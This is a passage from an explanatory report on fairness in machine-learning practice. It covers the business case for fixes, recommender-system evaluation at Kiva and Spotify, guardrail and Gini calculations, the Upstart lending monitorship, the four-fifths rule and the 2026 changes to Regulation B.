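The harm to each person is the same, but the business case supports the first fix and counts against the second. The calculation may also leave out people who are not customers, such as those whom a client's fraud detector wrongly flags. A company can avoid requiring every fix to be profitable by setting a guardrail, a limit on how far a business metric may fall when a team changes a system for another reason.

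Critics also worry that companies, once convinced, may make only superficial changes. The review cites Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024), who describe organisations adopting fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without addressing the underlying harm. Hadley and colleagues (2024) found companies that followed ethical practices only when these suited their business. Many practitioners shared this concern and said that arguments about profit tended to produce superficial compliance.

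Requests from customers can be more persuasive than predictions about long-term profit. In two studies cited in the review, work on explaining models' decisions won support once managers saw that customers wanted it. This is less certain to work for fairness, because customers will notice if a model's decisions come without explanations, but they can rarely tell whether it makes more mistakes about other people than about them.

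Regulation can justify a fix that would otherwise lose money, and practitioners often use the threat of it to win support, especially in companies with an established compliance department. But regulation can also lead to box-ticking. The review compares this to research by Edelman, who showed that US employers responded to discrimination law by creating procedures that could exist without any real reform. When the law is vague, courts may accept such procedures as evidence that a company took care, even if its practices stay the same.

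These arguments rest largely on practitioners' accounts of what persuaded their managers. A stronger test would compare outcomes for products whose teams made a business case with outcomes for those whose teams appealed to law or ethics.

For an advocate with no budget, a business case is probably still worth making. Fixing a problem for 500,000 people is worthwhile whatever the company's motives, and the data and skills the team acquires may make the next fix cheaper. But managers may come to expect every fairness project to pay for itself, which would give them a reason to refuse the ones that don't.

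### Specialist jobs since 2023

Dedicated jobs should reduce dependence on volunteers. Deng and colleagues write in their review that, since 2023, studies have increasingly reported specialist positions, including responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some companies have also set up committees to oversee the work. Two studies found that documenting how a model performs counted towards some practitioners' performance targets, the kind of recognition Rakova's interviewees lacked.

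The review nonetheless describes responsible AI teams as severely understaffed and especially short of designers and policy specialists. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said they had time for only superficial tests. The review also reports that responsible AI jobs are often insecure, but one of the three papers it cites for this is Rakova's, which uses interviews from 2019.

It is hard to tell how far the change has spread. Interviewing an AI ethics specialist shows that the job exists, but not how many companies have created one. The review also stops at August 2025, so it is a poor guide to whether companies have since cut or strengthened these teams.

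A specialist may also have no more power to stop a launch than a volunteer did. Hadley and colleagues proposed formal boards to review algorithms, with members from different departments and from outside the company. According to the review, such boards are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

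## Recommender-system teams working within business limits

Fairness specialists who can't stop a launch still have to produce evaluations that somebody will act on. Some of the most detailed research on how they do this concerns recommender systems, which choose and rank the songs, posts, jobs or loans each user sees. In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Smith (2025) studied people who build or evaluate such systems at the lending site Kiva, the music service Spotify and elsewhere.

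### Why standard metrics fit rankings badly

The loan model in the first section was wrong when it approved someone who would not repay or refused someone who would. A recommender produces a ranked list, and it is much less clear what counts as a mistake, or as a good outcome for a musician whose song is ranked seventh. Smith notes that there is rarely a correct list to compare the recommender's list with, so teams mostly treat clicks and similar behaviour as signs of a good recommendation.

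A song's position in a list also affects how many clicks it gets. Suppose a page shows four songs, which get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the clicks from top to bottom. If musicians from group A have the top two places and musicians from group B have the bottom two, group A gets 70% of the clicks. A toolkit that compares selection rates would find no gap, because each group has half the list.

A recommender also serves two groups, which researchers call consumers (the people who see the items) and providers (the people who supply them). A music service might suit male and female listeners equally well but rank songs by women low, and a change that helps new musicians might give listeners songs they like less.

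Finally, the system changes with use, because it learns from the clicks on its own recommendations. A song that starts at the top gets more clicks and so tends to stay there. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* that this makes a recommender hard to test before release. Old records show how people responded to old recommendations, so the team has to guess how they will respond to new ones.

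### Borrowers and lenders at Kiva

Kiva is a nonprofit website where people lend small sums, such as $25, to borrowers who lack access to ordinary finance. In its recommender system, the lenders are the consumers and the borrowers are the providers. A local lending partner has usually already paid out the loan, and Kiva's lenders replenish the partner's funds. So if nobody funds a loan on the site, the loss falls mainly on the partner's future borrowers.

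Smith and collaborators analysed interviews with 23 Kiva employees across nine teams and five countries. The employees had quite different ideas of fairness. Some wanted to do the most good or lose the least money, and others wanted to give underserved borrowers an equal chance. Some talked about lenders' own judgements of who deserved a loan, or about Kiva's duties to everyone involved.

One conflict is between impact and risk. Kiva's internal research suggested that many of the loans that help borrowers most are also less likely to be repaid. Recommending them helps poorer borrowers, but defaults leave lenders with less to relend. One employee argued that safe loans can therefore do more good. If borrowers repay 90% of the money and a lender keeps relending whatever comes back, $25 eventually funds 25/(1 − 0.9) = $250 of loans. With 80% repayment, it funds $125, so the riskier loans would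 have to do twice as much good per dollar to match the safer ones.

Lenders' preferences can also conflict with fairness to borrowers. Women have historically received about 80% of Kiva's loans, and employees said men were much less likely to get funding. Some lenders considered beauty salons unimportant. One employee worried about borrowers who did not smile in their photograph, perhaps because people in their culture rarely smile in photographs. Kiva could list neglected borrowers higher on the page, but if this drives lenders away, there will be less money for all borrowers.

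The figures for women also show that the choice of which group to promote depends on the comparison used. Kiva could promote women's loans because women have less access to finance than men worldwide, or men's loans because women do better than men on its website. A fairness metric can't determine which of these inequalities Kiva should correct.

Smith suggests serving several ideas of fairness on one page, for example with one row of high-impact loans and another of loans short of lenders. Kiva already had a row for loans unlikely to reach full funding. Someone would still have to decide the order of the rows.

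The study covers only employees' views, and one of Smith's collaborators was Kiva's head of data science, who helped find the first interviewees. It is still useful because Kiva's staff faced hard conflicts even though the organisation exists to widen access to finance, a purpose close to fairness.

### Choosing a metric at Spotify

As an intern at Spotify, Smith studied whether better guidance would help practitioners choose a metric. Smith built a prototype decision tree from 24 papers that proposed fairness metrics for rankings or recommendations. Fifteen practitioners each named a harm that a system they knew might cause, then answered the tree's questions until they reached a type of metric. For instance, they had to choose between consumers and providers, and between individuals and groups.

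Many practitioners got stuck while using the decision tree. One wanted to know whether recommendations reinforced stereotypes about countries, which could harm both listeners and musicians, but the tree required choosing one group. Four said the hardest question was whether to measure a group's share of all recommendations or its place in the ranking, and some of these four did not understand the technical terms.

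Four practitioners said that deciding between individual and group fairness was one of the easiest steps, yet all four chose an option that did not seem to fit their problem. One wanted to compare musicians from different countries, which is a comparison between groups, but chose individual fairness.

Another practitioner took the path that led to "utility" because the company already used this word for business goals, which would make it easier to persuade a product manager. This is a sensible way to win support, but it means that people can choose a metric more for its name than for what it measures.

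Practitioners did not want to make these decisions alone. An engineer said the choice was partly a product decision, and others would have consulted product managers, user researchers or a fairness expert. One recalled that at a previous employer, whichever engineer wrote the code for the metric had in practice made the decision.

The prototype may have caused some of the trouble. Smith acknowledges that it often allowed only one answer where several were reasonable. Smith also revised it five times during the interviews, so participants did not all use the same version. The study did not test whether the prototype led to better evaluations, but it does show that practitioners can struggle to choose a metric even with a guide designed for recommenders and a researcher helping them.

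### Three constraints and a good-enough evaluation

For *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025), Smith interviewed 21 experts in machine-learning fairness or recommender systems, 11 from industry and 10 from universities. The hour-long interviews covered how the experts evaluated fairness, what obstacles they faced and what they would improve. Smith and colleagues identify three constraints.

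The first obstacle is competing interests. Fairness evaluators often work separately from the team that owns the model, and that team wants to ship quickly. One expert described teams that expressed interest but had no time that quarter, and asked the evaluators to return in three to six months. The expert thought this was "totally reasonable". Interests also compete within the product. A service needs both users and advertisers, and giving new musicians more exposure may make recommendations less accurate for listeners.

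Evaluators lack power, and they lack access to data and users. A product manager or a country's laws may determine what counts as fair before the evaluator starts work. Many evaluators also lack demographic data. Talking to users would help, but one expert said that asking them about an unreleased feature was too great a public-relations risk, even if they signed confidentiality agreements. Another said it was impossible to test a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before release.

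The third constraint is the need for managers' support. Experts said fairness work had to help the company make money, or at least not hinder it. They also chose simple metrics because executives can get lost in the details. One expert accepted that simple metrics might make an evaluation worse but thought the team could improve it later.

Under these constraints, people settle for an evaluation that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing and saw it as a normal way to decide when time and information are short. Smith and colleagues use the term "pragmatic fairness" to describe how the three constraints lead to satisficing.

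Teams start making compromises when they choose which problem to work on. Some began with harms they already knew about, or with complaints on social media. Complaints make it easier to get managers' support, but they come only after the harm has happened. One team without access to the relevant users created test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended. This can reveal obviously bad recommendations, but the team still has to guess what a real nurse would think of what the system shows.

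Teams also test fewer groups than they would like. One expert's team had a list of 12 to 15 identity characteristics but could test only those that seemed to offer the most benefit for the effort. Another expert said that a music service might instead compare large and small producers, because the business already cares about that difference. Smith points out that such categories may overlap with race or income, for example if poorer musicians have worse recording equipment. Any such overlap makes the comparison more useful, but it can't replace a direct comparison by race.

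### Maximising fairness within a guardrail

Once a team has its results, it must decide how fair the model needs to be. Three of the industry experts avoided setting a fairness threshold and instead tried to make the model as fair as possible without letting business performance fall too far. One gave the example of allowing a drop of "no more than point something percent" in engagement (how much people use a feed) to fix a problem for the people who create posts. At that expert's company, viewers and creators might each have a team defending their interests, so the permitted drop had to be negotiated.

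This is a standard way to handle two goals at once: turn one of them into a limit and maximise the other. Let F(m) be the fairness of a candidate model m, E(m) its engagement, E₀ the engagement of the current model and g the guardrail. The team's problem is then:

maximise F(m), subject to E(m) ≥ (1 − g) × E₀

For example, users of a hypothetical video service watch an average of 40 minutes a day. The service measures fairness by dividing the average views per video for group B creators by the average for group A creators. The two groups' videos are equally good, so the service aims for a ratio of 1. Its engineers have built three new models.

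| Model | Minutes per user per day | Change in engagement | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40.00 | – | 0.60 |
| P | 39.96 | −0.1% | 0.65 |
| Q | 39.84 | −0.4% | 0.72 |
| R | 39.68 | −0.8% | 0.90 |

With a guardrail of 0.5%, engagement must not fall below 0.995 × 40 = 39.8 minutes. P and Q pass, R fails, and the company ships Q because it is fairer than P. At 0.3% it would ship P, and at 1% it would ship R. The person who sets the guardrail therefore chooses the model, perhaps without seeing the fairness results.

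The guardrail also hides what the company is giving up. Moving from P to Q lowers engagement by 0.3 percentage points and raises the ratio by 0.07. Moving from Q to R lowers engagement by another 0.4 points and raises the ratio by 0.18, nearly twice the gain per point of engagement lost, but the guardrail excludes R.

The company could instead make fairness the constraint:

maximise E(m), subject to F(m) ≥ f

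If f is 0.8, only R qualifies, so the company ships it and accepts the 0.8% loss. If f is 0.7, Q also qualifies, and the company ships Q because it has higher engagement. The company would choose the same model with the 0.5% guardrail, so reversing the problem doesn't guarantee a fairer result, and the level of the threshold matters at least as much.

But the two approaches differ when no new model is good enough. The current model always passes an engagement guardrail, because it is the baseline. If P, Q and R all lost too much engagement, the company could keep the current model, with its ratio of 0.60, without breaking any rule. With a fairness minimum of 0.8, the current model itself fails, so the company has to find a better one or withdraw the product. This makes fairness work more urgent than a guardrail does, and also explains why managers would resist a fairness minimum. Smith suggests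 that making fairness the constraint might be ideal, but expects business goals to take priority in most companies. US lenders face a related question when they decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity.

A guardrail this tight also requires many users. If viewing time has a mean and standard deviation of about 40 minutes, the service needs roughly 300,000 users on each model to measure a difference to within 0.2 minutes (0.5% of the mean). A large platform can do this easily, but a start-up might have to use a looser limit or accept that chance could decide which model passes.

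### The Gini coefficient

The video service could calculate its fairness ratio only because it knew each creator's group. Two experts whose teams lacked such data used metrics for the whole system instead. One mentioned the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In recommenders, it measures how unequally a system distributes exposure. It is 0 if every item gets the same exposure and approaches 1 if one item gets nearly all of it (*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, 2026).

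To calculate it, take every pair of creators, counting each pair in both orders, and add up the differences in their views. Then divide by twice the number of creators times the total views:

Gini = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N × Σxᵢ)

If four creators get 10, 20, 30 and 40 views, the differences between the six pairs add up to 100, or 200 when each pair is counted in both orders. The Gini coefficient is 200/(2 × 4 × 100) = 0.25, where 4 is the number of creators and 100 is their total views. The calculation uses no information about who the creators are, which makes it practical, but it can't show whether particular groups of creators get fewer views.

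| | Views in group A | Views in group B | Gap between group averages | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 and 20 | 30 and 40 | 20 | 0.25 |
| After two creators swap views | 10 and 40 | 30 and 20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After equal sharing within each group | 15 and 15 | 35 and 35 | 20 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the gap between the groups has disappeared, but the Gini coefficient is the same. In the third, the coefficient has improved, but group B still gets more than twice as many views as group A.

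In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) use a similar example, then ask whether the two kinds of inequality tend to occur together in practice. They analysed 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 175,000 people whose accounts other researchers had matched to US voter records. For each day, they calculated the Gini coefficient for likes and retweets, and the average gap between groups defined by gender, race, age or political affiliation.

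The two measures tended to rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 would mean that they ranked the days in the same order, and the correlation was as high as 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for combinations such as race and gender. The correlation was weaker when Ghosh and colleagues compared only the best-off and worst-off groups, and it was not statistically significant for political affiliation alone.

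This makes the Gini coefficient a reasonable warning sign, but the title's claim that reducing inequality "can improve" group fairness goes further than the evidence, because the researchers observed Twitter without changing it. A single viral tweet can raise both that day's Gini coefficient and the average for its author's group, so the measures may move together even if the system treats no group differently. A company that deliberately lowered the coefficient might only redistribute attention within the groups that already get the most. A low score isn't always desirable either, since a service could get one by showing spam as often as good videos.

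Ghosh and colleagues report that LinkedIn avoids versions of its product that increase overall inequality in experiments. This is a sensible use of an inequality metric, because a team that already runs experiments can add the check without collecting new data about its users.

### How much time large companies spend on fairness

Similar constraints exist at very large companies. Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommenders at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 said that their company had a fairness team, but they each spent 10% or less of their own time on fairness and more than half of it on building and testing models. Most were neutral about spending more time on fairness, and one said that improving "important" metrics had more impact.

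Practitioners usually started with fairness metrics from earlier projects and wrote more than five new ones in a typical project. They relied on intuition and experience, partly because they had little time to read research and found published metrics hard to adapt. About half had trouble re-using their company's earlier metrics because nobody had documented them properly. Some had thousands of user groups to consider, with too little data on many of them. They were also wary of published correction methods, and one said, "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster."

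The fairness teams typically joined only after a model was in live testing, and sometimes commented on outdated designs. Most practitioners could decide whether to follow the advice. One practitioner would normally agree to remove a single feature (a column of data) but wanted a broader discussion if a fix required a lot of work. Removing a feature may achieve little, though, if proxies for it remain.

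Practitioners had much better relations with company lawyers than with fairness teams. Lawyers joined at the start, when practitioners requested data, and gave clear reasons for their decisions. If they refused, one practitioner said, it was "a clear 'no'". Practitioners wanted equally clear guidelines from fairness teams. Fairness teams may not be able to provide them, because they may have to choose between conflicting metrics, whereas lawyers can often point to a rule. But companies could easily involve fairness teams earlier.

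The interviews date from 2022, so some of these companies may have changed their procedures since. Yan and colleagues spoke only to technical staff, and members of the fairness teams might have given different reasons why their advice was hard to use.

### Should practitioners accept these limits?

Smith defends pragmatic fairness using the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between pursuing perfect justice and making things more just. People can often see that one arrangement is better than another without agreeing on an ideal. Sen's approach suits machine learning because conflicting metrics usually rule out a model that is fair in every sense. Waiting for a perfect evaluation would leave users with the current system. One expert also pointed out that if a company earns nothing, its fairness work ends too.

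Fairness ideals can also be a poor guide to action. Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* describes a wider criticism that common fairness methods resemble ideal theories of justice and are of little use where injustice is structural and options are limited. One of Smith's earlier participants gave an example from dating apps. Showing users a more diverse range of people, which sounds fair, may expose some of those people to abuse from users prejudiced against them.

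The argument against pragmatism is that it can make a company's choices seem unchangeable. Smith acknowledges that research that focuses too heavily on practical solutions may reinforce existing power structures. An evaluator who always works within the guardrail never asks why it is set at 0.5%, or whether the company should build the product at all. The compromises can also cause harm, for instance when a team waits for complaints before looking for problems.

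Two experts proposed having panels of ordinary citizens, advised by specialists, choose metrics or thresholds, which would take some of the decision away from the company. OpenAI and Meta have funded such panels, but Smith notes that the companies tightly limited what people could decide and left them little room to object to a model's existence.

The argument that some progress is better than none is sound, but it supports any improvement, however small. In the video example, it justifies shipping P as much as Q or R. The constraints are also less fixed than they may seem to the people working under them. A start-up may lack the money for a better evaluation, but a company with a billion customers can decide to give its engineers more time. Such companies already let lawyers refuse requests for data, so they know how to make a requirement binding.

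Practitioners can work within a limit and still help others challenge it. The team at the video service could ship Q and also show managers the results for R. The managers would then know that giving up another 0.4 percentage points of engagement would have raised the fairness ratio from 0.72 to 0.90, and they would have to justify the guardrail against that gain.

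## Upstart and the dispute over a less discriminatory lending model

US lenders have had less freedom than recommender teams, who mostly decide for themselves how much performance to give up for fairness. Discrimination law could require a lender to replace its model if a fairer one met its business needs about as well, but nobody had settled how close the fairer model's performance had to be. Upstart, an online lending platform, spent more than three years working with an outside monitor that tried to answer this question for Upstart's model. The monitor's public reports describe the attempt in unusual detail.

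### From college data to a public monitorship

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014. Banks and investors fund the loans, and Upstart's machine-learning model estimates how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, which reduces the interest the investor earns. Another program turns these estimates into an interest rate. If the rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum, the applicant gets no loan. The model uses ordinary credit records and information about education, such as the average income of graduates from the applicant's college. Upstart said it wanted to approve more people with short credit histories.

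In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded in its report *Educational Redlining* that lenders charged graduates of colleges with many Black or Hispanic students more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to Upstart and other lenders. In December 2020, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil-rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm recounts this history in the last of its four public reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

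Relman Colfax, the monitor, worked with Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and a statistician from the consultancy BLDS. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024). That is a reason for caution, but the payment does not seem to have secured the monitor's agreement, since it publicly criticised Upstart on the most important point.

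Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges, as a group, had the same average as the rest. If graduates of one such college earned 10% more than the average for minority-serving colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so its reports can't show whether these changes helped.

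### The three-step test

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, or because of something that merely stands in for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. In its second report, also titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), Relman Colfax explains the three steps for judging disparate impact:

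1. Does the model put a protected group at a material disadvantage?
2. If so, does the model serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If it does, could another model reasonably serve the same need with a smaller disparity?

The other model in step 3 is a less discriminatory alternative. If one exists, keeping the original model is unlawful. In court, the lender has to prove the business need, while the people suing have to prove the disadvantage and show that an alternative exists.

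American Banker gives the example of a model that gives heavy weight to steady employment, which counts against women who left work for a few years to raise children. The lender could reduce that weight and check whether the model still predicts defaults well enough.

A fairness metric helps mainly with steps 1 and 3, where someone has to measure the disparity. It can't determine whether the model is lawful, because that also depends on whether anyone can find a workable alternative and how easily the lender could have reduced the disparity. A model with a large disparity may therefore be lawful even when one with a smaller disparity is not.

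### No close proxies, but a gap in approvals

Relman Colfax first looked for close proxies, variables that help a model only or mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic, like neighbourhood in the earlier example of a city's northern and southern halves. The monitor built a separate model to test how well Upstart's variables could predict an applicant's race, and found that no single variable appeared to be a meaningful predictor. It later reached a similar conclusion about sex. Some variables did predict whether an applicant was at least 62, but the monitor found no evidence that they were useful to Upstart's model mainly for that reason.

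These results are reassuring only about individual variables. A machine-learning model can combine two variables that seem harmless on their own into a proxy for race, and the monitor's method could not detect such combinations. Relman Colfax therefore said that it could not rule out proxies.

The monitor tested for disparate impact using the adverse impact ratio (here, the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's). Lenders usually have no record of race for loans of this kind, so the monitor inferred it from surnames and addresses with BISG. Someone given a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group. This avoids forcing uncertain cases into one group, but the ratio is still an estimate.

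The ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to white applicants' was below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2021. The monitor found the same in data from the third quarter of 2021 and in Upstart's own figures for the first quarter of 2022. Women had lower approval rates than men, and by early 2022 Hispanic applicants also had lower rates than white applicants, but these ratios stayed above 0.90. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for further investigation.

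The public reports leave out the exact ratios because Upstart considered them commercially sensitive. A ratio below 0.90 means that if lenders approved 50% of white applicants, they approved fewer than 45% of Black applicants. Outsiders can't tell how many fewer, so it's hard for them to judge how serious the problem was.

The comparison also deliberately made no allowance for differences in credit history. Even if the gap disappears among people with the same credit score, the score itself may contribute to the disparity, and a different score might predict repayment equally well. Relman Colfax stressed that the gap did not prove a legal violation, and said that in its experience with other credit models, such a gap for at least one group was not unusual. Its method nevertheless required a search for an alternative model because of the gap.

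### The search for an alternative

The monitor searched for alternatives in two ways. It trained versions of the model that left out different combinations of variables, and it changed the settings that control training. For each version, it measured both the disparities and the accuracy of the predictions. Relman Colfax would recommend an alternative only if it met several conditions:

- Its performance was not meaningfully worse than that of the existing model, called the baseline.
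- It passed the usual checks on whether a model is reliable.
- It did not push another group's ratio below 0.90, or significantly worsen one that was already below it.
- It did not make predictions meaningfully less accurate for another group.

The third condition allows an alternative to harm one group slightly in order to help another a lot. In a hypothetical case from the second report, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98, so a rule against lowering any group's ratio would block it.

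The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), focuses on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4. It measures accuracy with Upstart's own error score, where lower is better.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, and at least 0.90 |
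| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have earned more fees from either model, because it receives a fee for each accepted loan. The lenders and investors would have borne the direct losses and could have taken their money elsewhere.

The profit figures were calculated as if the baseline predicted every borrower's risk correctly, which makes any model with different predictions look worse. The monitor found signs that the baseline predicted too many defaults, so some of the extra loans might have done better than estimated. The monitor could not check this properly because Upstart had no repayment records for people it had turned down.

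Lending to more people can also harm those who can't repay. Relman Colfax found that Model 2 was essentially as good as the baseline at predicting only defaults, which suggests that most of its extra error came from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more of the people who went on to default, but it was also less likely to mistake reliable borrowers for defaulters.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

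### Two ways to compare the models

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on when an alternative model counts as meaningfully worse. Both started from the same kind of test, in which Upstart divides its loan records into several parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. The scores vary from part to part, so the average is uncertain.

The monitor calculated a range around the baseline's average and checked whether the alternative's average fell inside it. Upstart subtracted one model's score from the other's on each part, then tested whether the average difference was likely to be real.

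In the following invented example, a higher score means a more accurate model.

| Part left out | Baseline | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.666 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.004 |

The baseline's scores vary widely, and their average has a standard error of 0.010. At the 68% level the monitor chose, this gives a range of 0.690 to 0.710. The alternative's average of 0.696 is within that range, so the alternative passes the monitor's test.

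But both models do badly on part 1 and well on part 5, so the difference between their scores varies much less than the scores themselves. The 95% range for the difference is 0.002 to 0.006. This range excludes zero, so the alternative is very probably a little less accurate, and it fails the direct test.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. It doesn't show whether the difference matters, and with enough data it could detect a difference of 0.0001, which no investor would notice.

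The monitor's method has the opposite weakness, because a model whose scores vary more has a wider range, and its lender would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy than a lender with a stable model. The range also depends on how the test is set up. It was 10 points either side of Upstart's average error score with five parts, but would have been about 5 points with the 15 results that Upstart normally used. Model 2, at 4.8 points worse, would fall just inside the narrower range.

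Relman Colfax also checked whether a difference found in testing would persist. It trained a simplified baseline and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of the five parts. This supports the monitor's view that small differences may not last, but it is not strong evidence, because the check covered a single quarter and the monitor had used later data to decide which variables to remove.

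### The case for each side

Upstart argued that it differed from an ordinary bank because it depends on money from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions, and its business rests on making those predictions as accurate as possible. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, told American Banker that bank regulators had given no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default.

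Upstart's criteria for updating its model give this argument some support. It generally adopted a new model if the improvement was statistically significant and at least one point on the error score, so it can reasonably say that losing 4.8 points matters.

The monitor replied that Upstart already accepted a good deal of uncertainty whenever it released a model. Stephen Hayes, who led the work at Relman Colfax, told American Banker that if you think half a percentage point in a development test will decide whether a lender makes a profit, you are "probably kidding yourself". Some other lenders tolerate larger drops in accuracy and might reject an alternative only if a standard measure falls by more than 5%, the same drop that would lead them to rebuild a model already in use.

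More broadly, Relman Colfax was concerned that a strict standard would defeat the purpose of the search. Developers have already tuned the baseline to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will usually score at least slightly worse. A lender that insists on equal performance will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, and its testing may become "window-dressing". This is a strong argument against requiring exactly equal performance, but it doesn't show that the monitor's range allows the right amount of lost performance.

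It would make more sense to decide in advance how large a loss would matter to the business, as a recommender team does when it sets a guardrail. The lender and its critics would still disagree about the figure, but they would argue about money and approvals instead of standard errors.

The law did not settle the dispute either. Under official guidance on credit discrimination, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts required an alternative to be "equally effective", while others required only that it serve the lender's needs. The monitor knew of no court decision on a comparable case and accepted that a judge might side with Upstart.

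### What Upstart adopted

The impasse concerned one recommendation, and Upstart accepted nearly all the others. It improved the disparity tests it ran before each update and agreed to look for alternative models whenever a group's ratio was significantly below 0.90. It adopted a version of the monitor's proxy test and the monitor's other conditions for choosing an alternative model. It also limited the detail in some time-related variables so that they would reveal less about whether an applicant was elderly.

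Upstart also developed its own search method, which used adversarial debiasing. In this technique, a second model checks the first model's results for disparities during training and provides feedback that helps reduce them. Upstart said the method was efficient and effective, but the monitorship ended before Relman Colfax could verify this.

Upstart planned to use the new method to reduce disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80. It would normally use an older type of search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. It gave operational costs as the reason. The monitor recommended using the new method for any ratio below 0.90 if the method worked well.

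The gap between those thresholds can affect many people. Suppose lenders approve 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. Among 10,000 Black applicants, 900 fewer would be approved than at the white approval rate. Upstart would still search for an alternative, but not with the method it considered better.

According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Hoopes said that Upstart's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's recommendations. No public figures confirm this, and the final report gives no approval ratios for the model after the changes, so readers cannot tell whether three years of work narrowed the gap for Black applicants.

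### How toolkits misuse the four-fifths rule

The 0.80 threshold comes from employment, where the four-fifths rule began as a quick way to decide which employers to investigate. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to California in 1972. According to one account, its designers chose 80% as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. US agencies adopted the rule in 1978 and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination. Regulation B, the federal regulation on credit discrimination, does not mention it.

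Several fairness toolkits nevertheless present the rule as a general test. In its main example, Aequitas counted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair and applied this range even to false positive rates. AI Fairness 360 used the same range in a tutorial on medical spending. The documentation for Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring company pymetrics, described 0.8 as a legal requirement.

Fairlearn was the exception, because it suggested no threshold and did not call its ratio "disparate impact". But Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none and used the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360. People who have to make a decision want a number, and if one toolkit's careful documentation doesn't give them one, they may just take it from another.

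A passing ratio can also hide a large difference in refusals. If a lender approves 98% of group A and 96% of group B, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, which easily passes. But the lender refuses 2% of group A and 4% of group B, so people in group B are twice as likely to be turned down.

The 0.90 threshold used by the monitor, Relman Colfax, is also a convention, one it said many financial institutions used. It argued that a stricter threshold makes sense for lending software because developers can change an automated model and measure the effects more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test. More importantly, the monitor used the threshold to decide when to start looking for an alternative, whereas a toolkit that reports a "pass" or "fail" encourages people to stop at that result.

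### US lending law in late 2026

At the end of the monitorship, all the parties asked regulators for clearer guidance on when a lender should adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Two years later, the main US regulator of consumer lending removed the rule that the question depended on.

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the agency removed the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the law came in. In the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the CFPB says the changes clarify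 lenders' obligations. The agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so lenders still have a legal reason to check for close proxies. But Regulation B no longer supports a claim that a lender broke the law by keeping a model when a fairer one would have met its needs. On the CFPB's reading, Upstart could now ignore Model 2 even if it were as accurate as the baseline.

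The change does not cover every loan. Mortgages and other home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Act generally does not cover the personal loans at the centre of the Upstart dispute.

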